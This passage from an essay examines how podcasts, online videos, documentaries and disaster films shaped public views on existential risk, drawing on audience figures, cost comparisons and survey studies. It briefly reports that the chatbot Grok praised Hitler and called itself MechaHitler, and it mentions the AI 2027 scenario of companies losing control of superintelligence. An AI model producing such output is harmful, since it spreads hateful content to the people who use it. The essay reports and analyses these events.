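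The study had no comparison group, but outside news is unlikely to explain a change within about an hour, so the event itself very probably changed the answers. It is less clear that the event changed beliefs. People who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously, and nobody asked them again later. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result. However, he and Kestin published the figures for experts and listed most of these weaknesses themselves.

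The survey also measured the effect of a talk and a discussion, and did not record who had read the book. If the change lasted, it would suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares can shift the views of curious newcomers by several percentage points in an evening. A random sample of the public, most of whom would never have come to the talk, might react quite differently.

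## Podcasts, online video and documentaries

Since about 2017, many people have probably come across these arguments by hearing an author talk for two or three hours on a podcast or watching a half-hour film on YouTube, without opening any of the books. The makers of these programmes can often measure how long people listened or watched, but know much less about whether anyone changed their mind.

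### What a long interview adds and leaves out

The median episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast lasts 2 hours and 20 minutes, or about 21,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace, whereas a newspaper review of *The Precipice* had perhaps 1,000. With more time, an author can explain where a number came from, and the host can follow up on an unsatisfying answer. To prepare for episode *#72*, his 2020 interview with Toby Ord, Rob Wiblin copied 87 facts out of *The Precipice*. They went through the main risks and then discussed how anyone can learn about disasters that have never happened. Ord also said how hard it would be for even an engineered disease to kill everyone, a qualification that a short news item would probably have left out.

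The guest in a long interview usually faces no opponent, because hosts tend to invite people whose ideas they like and don't want to put off future guests. There is also usually no editor to cut weak passages or fact-checker to call the guest's sources. A host can make up for some of this by preparing objections, as Greg Kestin did when he questioned Nate Soares at Harvard.

### The podcasts and their audiences

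The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2025) publishes unusually full figures for its podcast, which began in 2017. Between 2020 and 2024, annual listening rose from about 129,000 hours to 375,000, and subscribers rose from 32,000 to 99,000. The show released 45 interviews in 2024, but listening averaged less than four hours per subscriber, or under two typical episodes, so many subscribers evidently listen rarely or never.

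The podcast then grew quickly on YouTube, which accounted for 20% of listening and watching time in 2024 and 64% in June 2025. The charity warned that this growth might be less exciting than it looked, because YouTube viewers may be less engaged. 80,000 Hours said in August 2026 that its interviews reached "tens of thousands of people", a small audience for broadcasting but a large one for a long conversation about pandemics or AI.

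Sam Harris, a writer with a background in neuroscience and philosophy, has a much bigger following. His guests on *Making Sense* have included Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill. Harris doesn't seem to publish audience figures, but Net Influencer, a marketing site, counted 596,000 YouTube followers in about 2023 and estimated 50,000 to 70,000 views per episode. These figures exclude people who listen through a podcast app. According to MyPodcastData's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, only subscribers to his site can hear every episode in full, so some listeners may miss the later part of an argument.

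The podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI and nuclear weapons, had roughly 1 million views on YouTube when Abramovitch and Chen (2025) credited it with 17 million in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a comparison of the cost of various channels. A video maker pointed out in the comments that 17 million was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and Marcus Abramovitch agreed. About 12 million of those views belonged to three videos about killer drones and nuclear war.

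Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel run general interview shows, and each interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky at length in 2023. Their listeners also come for scientists, historians and company founders, so some hear about extinction without looking for it. Austin Chen wanted to include Patel in the cost comparison because he reaches important people. Abramovitch left him out because he thought very few of Patel's videos counted as AI safety, and because nobody he had asked to name AI safety YouTubers had mentioned Patel. But one interview on a general show may persuade more newcomers than a hundred on a specialist show.

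### Josh Clark's *The End of the World*

Josh Clark also started with a general audience, as co-host of *Stuff You Should Know*, a podcast that explains a wide range of topics. StarTalk (2019) reported that the show had recently passed a billion downloads. His ten-part series about existential risk, *The End of the World*, began with three episodes on 7 November 2018, and the rest followed on Wednesdays and Fridays. Radio Ink reported that his experts included astrobiologists, philosophers, economists and transhumanists.

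Clark told Brooklyn Paper, in *Doomsday talk*, that the ideas first attracted him intellectually and that he grew more worried as he did the research. He came to think that AI might be the biggest threat. He is one of the few people who have described their views before and after months with the subject, but he also chose whom to interview. For the episode *Embracing Catastrophe*, he interviewed four Oxford philosophers, including Bostrom and Ord, and a law professor from Oklahoma. His listeners could therefore hear Ord on existential risk more than a year before *The Precipice* came out.

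iHeartMedia, which released the series, doesn't seem to have published an audience figure for it. The billion downloads belong to the older show, and there is no way to tell how many of its listeners wanted ten episodes about extinction.

### Online video and what it cost

Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science videos, has about 24 million subscribers on its English channel and 2 million each in German and Spanish. Existential risk is one of its many subjects. Rational Animations, a smaller channel, focuses on AI safety and related ideas. It told Abramovitch and Chen that it had received and spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in their comparison combined. At least $2.8 million came from Open Philanthropy, which distributed much of Dustin Moskovitz's money and has also funded Kurzgesagt. Another $400,000 came from the FTX Future Fund.

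80,000 Hours started its own channel, *AI in Context*, in July 2025. The first long video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which companies build superintelligence within a few years and may lose control of it. The second was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. By late December 2025 the results, with staff time included in the costs, were:

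| | *AI 2027* | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | about $0.40 |

Each dollar spent on the first video bought almost nine hours of viewing. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement buys about eight minutes per dollar. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* used an average of two hours per dollar to justify paying twenty people to make such videos full time for three months.

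But viewers watched, on average, only about ten of the *AI 2027* video's 34 minutes. The team guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. On those guesses, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The video makers admitted that they didn't know who was watching or whether the video changed what anyone did.

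Abramovitch and Chen tried to deal with this by multiplying viewing time by three scores: the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed an important message, and how far a donor agreed with that message. The scores are largely matters of taste, and even the raw data were uncertain. The video maker who had corrected the podcast figure calculated 389 adjusted minutes per dollar for his own short videos, compared with 18 on the list. Abramovitch disputed the costs he used, partly because Abramovitch counted unpaid weeks at the video maker's usual rate.

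Advertising can also inflate views. One reader was suspicious of an earlier 80,000 Hours video about AI, which had 1.1 million views but only about 500 likes, or one like for every 2,200 views. The *AI 2027* video had one like for every 24 views. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and paid mentions by YouTubers. It then concluded that this marketing wasn't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, and planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

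Popular videos can also make misleading arguments. A critic of the *AI 2027* video complained that viewers might not realise how far its conclusions depended on the scenario authors' own guesses, and that it implied most experts agreed with them. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought existing methods were unlikely to lead to AI as generally capable as people. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the video should still have told viewers in 2025 about the disagreement.

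The third video, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly addressed this complaint. 80,000 Hours interviewed Soares for five hours, and also spoke to Patel, Democratic congressman Bill Foster, and Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI. The presenters included their own disagreements with the book. One viewer praised the production but thought it might be too technical for the general public, and another couldn't understand why the AI in the story acted as it did.

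Even a video with ten million views is a small part of what people watch about AI. *Memes > Doom* examined roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, which had more than 2 billion views in total. Complaints that AI was spoiling art and creative work made up the largest group of negative videos, and extinction was less prominent. The exact proportions are uncertain because language models sorted the videos and the sample came from keyword searches.

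### *The AI Doc* and other documentaries

Before 2026, documentaries about AI were more likely to cover narrower dangers. *Unknown: Killer Robots* (2023), for instance, was about AI in warfare. *The Daily Telegraph*'s reviewer noticed some hyperbole but thought it gave a sense of how advanced the technology already was.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* had a more ambitious subject and much better-known film-makers. Daniel Roher, who had made the Oscar-winning *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell, and its producers included two of the people behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would inherit. He interviewed Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, enthusiasts such as Peter Diamandis, and critics of the industry such as Emily Bender and Timnit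 Gebru. Few podcasts present so many opposing views in 104 minutes, though none of the film's guests had long to explain their views.

The film opened at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and in American cinemas two months later. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 critics' reviews as positive. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, wanted people to discuss AI more often, and ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) called the film "must-see". The critic at Big Picture Big Sound found it a solid but slightly unfocused introduction, and thought it might be valuable in ten years as a record of how confused everyone was.

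Its cinema audience was small. It reportedly took $1.3 million, which may cover only the first few days. At $12 a ticket, that is about 110,000 people and 190,000 hours of viewing, less than a seventh of the viewing hours for the *AI 2027* video. But people who buy a cinema ticket usually stay to the end, and these figures leave out anyone who watched at home.

ScreenAnarchy recommended seeing it with *Ghost in the Machine*, Valerie Veatch's documentary about AI, which had opened at Sundance a day earlier. Veatch focused on support for eugenics among the founders of Silicon Valley. The two films gave audiences quite different reasons to distrust the industry, only one of which was about extinction.

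### Where effective altruists first heard of the movement

The best evidence that any of these programmes recruited people comes from the Effective Altruism Survey, which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs every year or two. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, asked members of the movement where they had first heard of it. These were the three most common answers, with those from 2024, the latest survey with published results:

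| First heard through | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 13.1% | 12.7% |

Harris's show accounted for 62.6% of the podcasts people named in 2022, or about 145 people. In 2024, 50.7% of the 136 people who had first heard through a podcast named his show. Excluding those who didn't name one, his share was about 58%, so his lead over other hosts may hardly have changed. *The Tim Ferriss Show* came next with 8.8%. Podcasts overall mattered most to people who joined between 2015 and 2022, and less to those who joined later.

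The answers about books are a reason not to credit works on existential risk with too many recruits. In 2024 the four titles people named most often were two Peter Singer books about giving, MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, and Yudkowsky's online Harry Potter story. Earlier research by the same team suggested that about 60% of the movement's longtermists had first prioritized another cause. Someone might join because of malaria nets and start to worry about extinction only after a few years among people who already did.

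The survey's results also depend on who receives the link. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours from 15.8% to 11.5%. Advertising also complicates the trend. A reader of the 2022 results pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on expanding the longtermist part of the movement, so he expected the channels it paid for to bring in a growing share of members.

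None of this can show what listeners in general believe. Suppose a million people hear Harris discuss effective altruism and 1,000 of them join, while 10,000 people hear a small philosophy podcast and 100 join. A survey of members would correctly show that Harris brought in ten times as many recruits, but the small show would have persuaded one listener in 100 and Harris one in 1,000. The survey would also miss the 999,000 people who heard Harris and didn't join, including any who thought the idea was absurd. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a 2025 survey of American adults, estimated that only about 1% really knew what effective altruism was.

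### Hosts and guests from the same circle

Podcasts have connections like the one Émile Torres criticised in MacAskill's book launch. Ord was a trustee of 80,000 Hours when Wiblin interviewed him for its podcast. Wiblin told listeners he had known Ord for eight years and called him "a bit of a modern Carl Sagan character". Harris's company took a pledge to donate through Giving What We Can, the charity that Ord founded. Someone from the charity later said this episode had contributed significantly to the 2020 jump in recruits from podcasts.

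Friendship and shared funding affect which questions a host asks. They don't make a guest's claims false, and a host who knows the subject well can ask better questions than a stranger. But a host who already accepts that future people matter may spend an hour on how to protect them and never ask whether it is a loss if they aren't born. A listener who then tries three more shows from the same circle may think four independent people have checked the argument.

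Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme at 80,000 Hours, replied to a related complaint in October 2026. She denied that the charity cut off other views about how to do the most good. She said it had an opinion and had published a ranked list of the world's problems for more than a decade. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the charity hides its position, but a listener who wants to hear the best case against that position will get more from the interviews with Ball and Foster.

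The hosts also don't all depend on the same donors. Harris sells subscriptions, and *The Cognitive Revolution*, an AI podcast that Abramovitch and Chen rated among the most cost-effective, had earned about $500,000 over two years, mostly from sponsors. Subscribers and advertisers can influence a show too, but they have no particular reason to want its listeners to believe in existential risk.

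## Disaster films and their measured effects on audiences

Researchers have studied the audiences of disaster films more closely than the readers of any book about existential risk. After watching, people were generally more worried and more likely to say they would act, but their views on policy changed much less. News coverage of a film sometimes affected people who never watched it. Most of the researchers asked about nuclear weapons or climate change rather than human extinction, so their results are only indirect evidence of how films affect beliefs about existential risk.

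Campaigners have some reason to expect more from a film than from a pamphlet. Viewers can become absorbed in a story, which psychologists call "narrative transportation". They then care what happens to the characters and have less attention left for questioning the film's message. Experiments suggest that films can change political views. The political scientists Kenneth Mulligan and Philip Habel randomly assigned students to watch a film about abortion and found that it increased support for legal abortion. In a similar experiment, *Wag the Dog*, a comedy in which a president's advisers invent a war, made students more willing to believe in government conspiracies.

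Unlike those students, who had to watch whatever the researchers chose, ordinary audiences choose their own films and have often read or argued about them before seeing them.

### *The Day After* and a night of telephone interviews

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, the largest for a television film up to then. The film follows people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas. Soviet missiles hit about halfway through, and many of the survivors die slowly of radiation sickness. The screenwriter, Edward Hume, used Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* as a source. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

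Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons sent out kits for viewing parties, and one campaigner boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The White House was worried, and according to Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), it arranged talking points for officials and conservative columnists, and a telephone line that talk shows could use to reach people at the Defense Department.

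*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a telephone survey of public opinion on the night of the film's broadcast, covering 510 people across the United States before it and 418 after. Support for a nuclear freeze by both superpowers did not change, nor did opposition to unilateral disarmament. People did not think nuclear war was any more likely or more terrible than before. Controlling for age, education, sex and political party made no real difference to these results.

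This is good evidence against a large effect on policy views. But with samples of this size, the researchers could confidently rule out chance only if support for the freeze moved by about five percentage points or more. They would probably have missed a shift of three points, which would have meant three million viewers. Support also had little room to grow. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and put support for a mutual freeze at 77%, with few differences by sex, age, income or education.

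The one clear change after *The Day After* was in President Reagan's favour. Interviewers asked whether nuclear war was more likely under him or under Walter Mondale, who hoped to replace him. The share who declined to pick either man rose from nearly 47% before the film to 58% afterwards. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people side with their leader when they feel threatened. Secretary of State George Shultz may have contributed by telling ABC viewers straight after the film that preventing such a war was already the aim of American policy.

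Crossen and colleagues also checked whether people had contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services or antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. This is less surprising given Fiske's review, which found that most Americans did nothing about nuclear war beyond telling pollsters they favoured a freeze.

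Before a television film about nuclear war aired, some psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone, and education specialists worried about its effect on children. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner (1986) telephoned parents the night after the broadcast and found that the film had not been very upsetting overall. Older children were more upset than younger ones, probably because they better understood what the pictures meant.

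Many adults seem to have interpreted the film in line with opinions they already had. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme interviewed about it. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, thought the film was propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it would wake up complacent people. The families agreed on what the film was meant to promote, and neither changed sides.

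### Watching a film or hearing about it

*Fallout From The Day After* (1989) found much larger effects. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that their own political efforts could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

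These results can be reconciled with the telephone survey because Adams's team asked mostly about policy and the risk of war, while Schofield and Pavelchak also asked about feelings, hopes and intentions. Someone can become much gloomier about nuclear war without changing their mind about a treaty. The timing also differed. Adams's team began interviewing on the day of the broadcast, after weeks of publicity. If the publicity had already alarmed people, that alarm was in the baseline and could not show up as a change.

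Many of the effects Schofield and Pavelchak found appeared across their whole sample, not only among viewers. They concluded that the public controversy had contributed to the film's impact. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman had also argued in 1985 that much of the effect came from media attention rather than from watching the film.

If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers would understate the film's effect. But real events could also have alarmed both groups. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany, and arms talks with the Soviet Union had stalled.

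In a small study, *When Imagination Defies Television* (1985), Steyaert questioned 63 students before and after they saw the film and compared them with 316 who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, the opposite of what campaigners wanted. Steyaert suggested that the discussion had made non-viewers think about nuclear war without the film's horrors in mind, but he acknowledged that most other studies did not show the same pattern.

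News coverage does not always affect audiences more than viewing does. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a miniseries about a Soviet takeover of the United States, which it had made partly to look politically balanced after *The Day After*. Silvo Lenart and Kathleen McGraw found that media attention to the series changed only some attitudes. Watching it made several attitudes more conservative among people on both the left and the right.

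The gloom of late 1983, whatever its cause, did not begin a long rise in fear. Powell notes that Americans' sense that nuclear war was close had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* appeared. Averages can miss the reaction of one important viewer, such as Reagan, who wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed".

### Less sure about climate change but readier to act

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, which 20th Century Fox released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic and quickly brings on a new ice age. A giant wave floods Manhattan, and storms freeze people almost instantly. Scientists could not rule out a shutdown of the current, but the wave and the freezing were nonsense. Perhaps 70 to 100 million people had seen the film by mid-September.

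Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, questioned 1,118 filmgoers in six German cities immediately before and after they saw it. They expected the film to make climate change seem more probable, and were surprised by the answers:

| How probable is climate change? | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
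| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% |

About 91% of viewers thought climate change probable before the film and 89% afterwards, so it created few new sceptics. Many viewers did become less certain. Of the 461 who had answered "very probable", 230 moved to "rather probable" and 17 chose an even less probable answer. But viewers left more willing to act against climate change, or to demand that politicians act.

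Reusswig and colleagues thought that viewers had expected climate change to bring slow warming, melting ice and perhaps more floods, whereas the film showed sudden cold. Some viewers may have transferred their doubts about the plot to climate change itself and become less sure that it would happen.

Viewers who become less sure of a danger could still become more willing to act, because willingness depends on how bad the danger seems as well as how likely it is. A woman might enter the cinema 95% sure that the climate will change, expecting only hotter summers. She might leave 80% sure, because the instant freezing was absurd, but with flooded cities and millions of refugees in mind. She can reasonably be less certain than before and keener to cut emissions, since even a "rather probable" danger is likely enough to justify action.

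Viewers may also have said they were willing to act because it seemed the right answer after seeing the film. When asked about its main message, 82% chose the answer about saving the climate to avoid a disaster. The researchers had no comparison group because they decided they lacked the time and money for one, and answering the same questions twice might have affected the replies.

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) found the same combination of more concern and less belief in Norwich, England. The researchers collected 301 completed questionnaires from people in a cinema foyer during one week in June 2004. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26% of people became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and 61% did not change. But people thought themselves slightly less likely to experience climate change in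 their own lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

Only 5% of the Norwich audience came because they were interested in films about climate change or the environment, whereas 36% of the German audience gave the climate as a reason for coming. Prior interest in the subject is therefore less likely to have skewed the Norwich results. However, about a quarter of the 404 people who started the survey did not finish it, and they may have been the least impressed.

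Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose in Norwich, although the film was about neither. Concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not rise significantly. This suggests that the film increased worry about the environment in general. If people had merely given higher scores to everything the second time, concern about the other problems should have risen too.

After the film, 44% said they would try to do more about climate change, and another 25% said they would try some small things. Fewer than 3% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. A month later, eleven people accepted the researchers' invitation to return and discuss the film. One admitted that "the feelings fade" as daily life takes over. Another said he thought about it much as he had thought about a zombie horror film. Some had looked for ways to help, but the most common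 result was more recycling, which does little about climate change. Eleven volunteers can't represent everyone who saw the film, though they are more likely than most to have remained interested.

For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed representative samples of Americans a week before the film opened and again four weeks later. He added extra people who had seen the film to the later sample to compare them with people who had not. He concluded that the film had considerably affected how its viewers saw the risks of global warming. His surveys covered weeks instead of hours and weren't limited to cinema audiences, but viewers had chosen to see the film, so they may already have differed from non-viewers.

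He also found that many Americans, whether or not they had seen the film, were concerned about global warming, but fewer actively worried about it. He thought this helped explain why they gave the problem a low priority. A film can therefore leave people more concerned about a problem without making it a much higher priority for them.

### *Don't Look Up* and party loyalty

Netflix released the satire *Don't Look Up* in December 2021. In it, two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the Earth, but politicians play down the danger, a technology billionaire tries to make money from it, and nearly everyone dies. The film-makers had climate change in mind, and researchers have mostly asked viewers about climate change rather than comets or extinction.

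People watched 150 million hours of *Don’t Look Up* in one week, the equivalent of about 65 million complete viewings. In *Did Don’t Look Up cause more people to look up?*, Marshall and Lu, who work for the climate campaign group Potential Energy, describe a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. They report that Democrats who watched the film became 1% more supportive of immediate government action on climate, independents became 9% more supportive, and Republicans became 15% less supportive.

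If the three groups were equally common among viewers, the average would be a fall of less than 2%. A researcher who looked only at the average could easily conclude that the film had no effect, even though it had pushed large numbers of people in opposite directions. But it is hard to know how much of this the film caused. The results show a change in viewers' opinions only if the researchers measured the same people's views beforehand or otherwise accounted for differences that existed before the viewing. A Republican who watched because friends were complaining about the film may already have been unusually hostile to climate policy.

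Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 Americans in April and May 2022 for *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film more strongly favoured protecting the environment. This could be consistent with Marshall and Lu's result, despite the apparent contradiction. If, for example, 100 Republicans watched the film, and 20 were absorbed while 80 found it smug, the 20 might become more supportive of climate policy while the group as a whole became less supportive.

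Merry and Payne's result fits the theory of persuasion through stories, but it doesn't establish that absorption changed anyone's mind. People who already worry about climate change are more likely to find a satire about ignored scientists absorbing, so their political views may have caused the absorption instead of the other way round. A single survey, taken four months after the release, can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

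### How researchers tried to isolate the effect of *Oppenheimer*

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, opened in July 2023 and earned nearly $1 billion. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, hoped it would be "a wake-up call to global leaders and citizens alike". Researchers tested whether the film had this effect in Italy, one of five European countries believed to host American nuclear weapons.

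Researchers surveyed 1,003 Italians about nuclear weapons in April, before *Oppenheimer* came out. They surveyed another 1,095 in September, partly because some questions in the April survey had translation errors. By then 214 people had seen the film, 674 planned to and 207 did not want to. The viewers were younger, with an average age of 38, and 51% of them had higher education, compared with 27% of those who did not want to see it, so a simple comparison would have mixed up the effect of the film with the effects of age and education.

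The researchers therefore estimated how likely each person was to have seen the film, using characteristics such as age, sex, education, region and political views. They then gave more weight to people whose choice to see or skip the film was unlikely given those characteristics. Suppose that 60 out of 100 young graduates see a film, but only 10 out of 100 older people without degrees do. Each older viewer counts ten times, so that the 10 of them represent all 100, and each young viewer counts about 1.7 times, so that the 60 represent all 100. Among non-viewers, each young graduate counts 2.5 times and each older person about 1.1 times. Viewers and non-viewers now have the same mix of young graduates and older people, which makes comparing them fairer.

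They also tried matching, which compares each viewer with non-viewers who, according to the same estimates, had been about equally likely to see the film. Neither method can correct for unmeasured differences, such as a lifelong fascination with the Cold War.

Support for arms control negotiations was 4–8% higher among viewers of the film on a seven-point scale, or roughly a quarter to half a point. Watching the film did not make people more likely to want American weapons out of Italy, and it had no consistent effect on support for the spread or use of nuclear weapons.

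As another check, the researchers predicted which people in the April survey would later see the film. In April, likely viewers and likely non-viewers supported arms control about equally. By September, actual viewers supported it more than non-viewers did. But the result depended on how the researchers made the predictions and comparisons. The rise was statistically significant in 51 of the 90 versions of the analysis they tried.

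Among people who had not seen the film, those who planned to see it should have had much the same views as those who did not, once the researchers had adjusted for other differences. But in about 35% of the versions of the analysis, the two groups' views on arms control differed significantly. Either the adjustments had failed to make the groups comparable, or publicity about the film had influenced people who were interested in it. This was the most awkward result, because both explanations make it harder to attribute the rise to watching the film itself, though campaigners would presumably welcome an effect from the publicity too.

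The pattern is consistent with the film's content. *Oppenheimer* presents the bomb as both terrifying and an extraordinary achievement, and one critic had predicted that audiences would leave thinking mainly about how exciting the project was. A viewer could reasonably want countries to negotiate limits on such weapons without wanting their own side to give them up.

### A trailer for *A House of Dynamite*

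Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows American officials through the 18 minutes before a nuclear missile, launched by an unknown enemy, reaches Chicago. Shortly before the premiere, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned a test of the film's two-minute trailer. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, reports that 1,000 Americans watched the trailer and another 1,000 watched something unrelated.

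Of the people who saw the trailer, 75.6% wanted a world without nuclear weapons, 74.3% thought the United States should work to reduce them globally, and 68.8% said that reducing the risks was important to them personally. All three views were more common among them than in the other group. They were also less likely to say that nuclear weapons keep Americans safe, though 44.9% did.

With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of four or five points would be unlikely to arise by chance. But Kimball gives no percentages for the people who watched something else, so the trailer might have raised support for a world without nuclear weapons by three points or by twenty. He also doesn't say whether the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, which would make this test better than the surveys of cinema audiences. The percentages mean little without a comparison. NTI's *Why A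 House of Dynamite is a Wake-Up Call for Gen Z* reports that 37% of Gen Z think having nuclear weapons makes them safer. That is lower than the share among people who had just seen the trailer, but the two groups differ in age and probably in much else.

The same article recommends the film as a way to get young people involved and invites them to join NTI's work. NTI therefore had an interest in a favourable result, as did Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association. Their interest is a good reason to want the full figures, though it doesn't make the test wrong.

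Kimball expects that people who see the whole film "will surely feel even more strongly". This is plausible for their fear, but less so for their views on policy. In the film, American interceptors fail to stop the missile. Kimball takes this as a reason to distrust missile defence and reduce nuclear arsenals, but another viewer might decide that the country needs better interceptors. An earlier frightening film, *The Day After*, helped the president whose policies its director opposed.

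A trailer test measures what people say after watching two minutes of film, and in Norwich some of the concern had faded within a month. NTI could have surveyed the same 2,000 people again a few weeks later for much less than the cost of another film, and would have learned far more about whether this one was likely to help.

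## Optimist books that answered the warnings

In several popular books, writers argued that people worried too much about catastrophe, whereas most authors and film-makers who warned about it thought the public worried too little. These optimists pointed out that earlier predictions of doom had mostly been wrong, and some thought the warnings themselves did harm.

### Simon, Kahn and Ridley on failed forecasts

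In 1980 *Global 2000*, a report for President Carter, warned that if trends continued, the world of 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable. The economist Julian Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn answered it with *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), a collection of essays by specialists. They rewrote the report's main prediction to describe a world that would be "less crowded (though more populated)", less polluted and more stable. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist by arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war and recover, but this book was mainly about food, energy, minerals and pollution.

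The economist Julian Simon thought shortages tend to correct themselves. When copper runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it, miners look for more and engineers find substitutes, as telephone companies did when they switched to glass fibre. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was partly lucky, because Ehrlich would have won the same bet over many other ten-year periods. But Ehrlich had also predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and those famines did not happen.

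The science writer Matt Ridley made a broader case in *The Rational Optimist* (2010). He argued that trade lets people specialise and combine one another's ideas, so a solution can appear without anybody having planned it. He thought pessimists go wrong because they extend a trend into the future and assume nobody will respond to it.

Some forecasts fail because people respond to them. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. The warning was not a false alarm, because governments acted on it.

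Adaptation also takes time. The price of copper rises over months or years, which gives millions of people time to react, but an engineered virus might come without warning. Ridley had seen a sudden failure himself as chairman of Northern Rock, a British bank that grew quickly until 2007, when it suffered the country's first bank run in more than a century. Bill Gates, reviewing *The Rational Optimist* in *The Wall Street Journal*, complained that it left out bioterrorism and dismissed pandemics too briefly.

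### Steven Pinker on the harm that warnings do

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker used dozens of graphs to show that people were living longer, safer and richer lives, and he addressed existential risk directly in a chapter called "Existential Threats". He did not think progress was guaranteed. In Reason's *Steven Pinker Loves the Enlightenment*, he says of its gains that "we're always in danger of losing them".

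In an essay adapted from the chapter, Pinker argued that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, in reply to people who defend warnings on the ground that unnecessary precautions do little harm. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. This is a strong point against drastic remedies. For example, if countries had to enforce a ban on superintelligence against one another, they could end up fighting over a danger that was never real.

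He also argued that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a long list of exotic dangers draws attention away from nuclear war and climate change. The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi counts against this, at least for AI, because people who read about extinction did not become less concerned about current harms. Pinker may still be right about money and officials' time, which are more limited than concern.

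His greatest fear was fatalism. He argued that people who believe humanity is doomed have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press their governments about nuclear weapons. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked grim and "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

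But nearly 80% of all respondents in that survey also agreed that people needed to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, so many evidently wanted both to protect their families and to change the world. The survey also cannot show that warnings made anyone fatalistic. The research on *The Day After* found that people lost some faith that their efforts could prevent nuclear war but became more likely to say they would try.

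### Cheap imagination and incompetent killers

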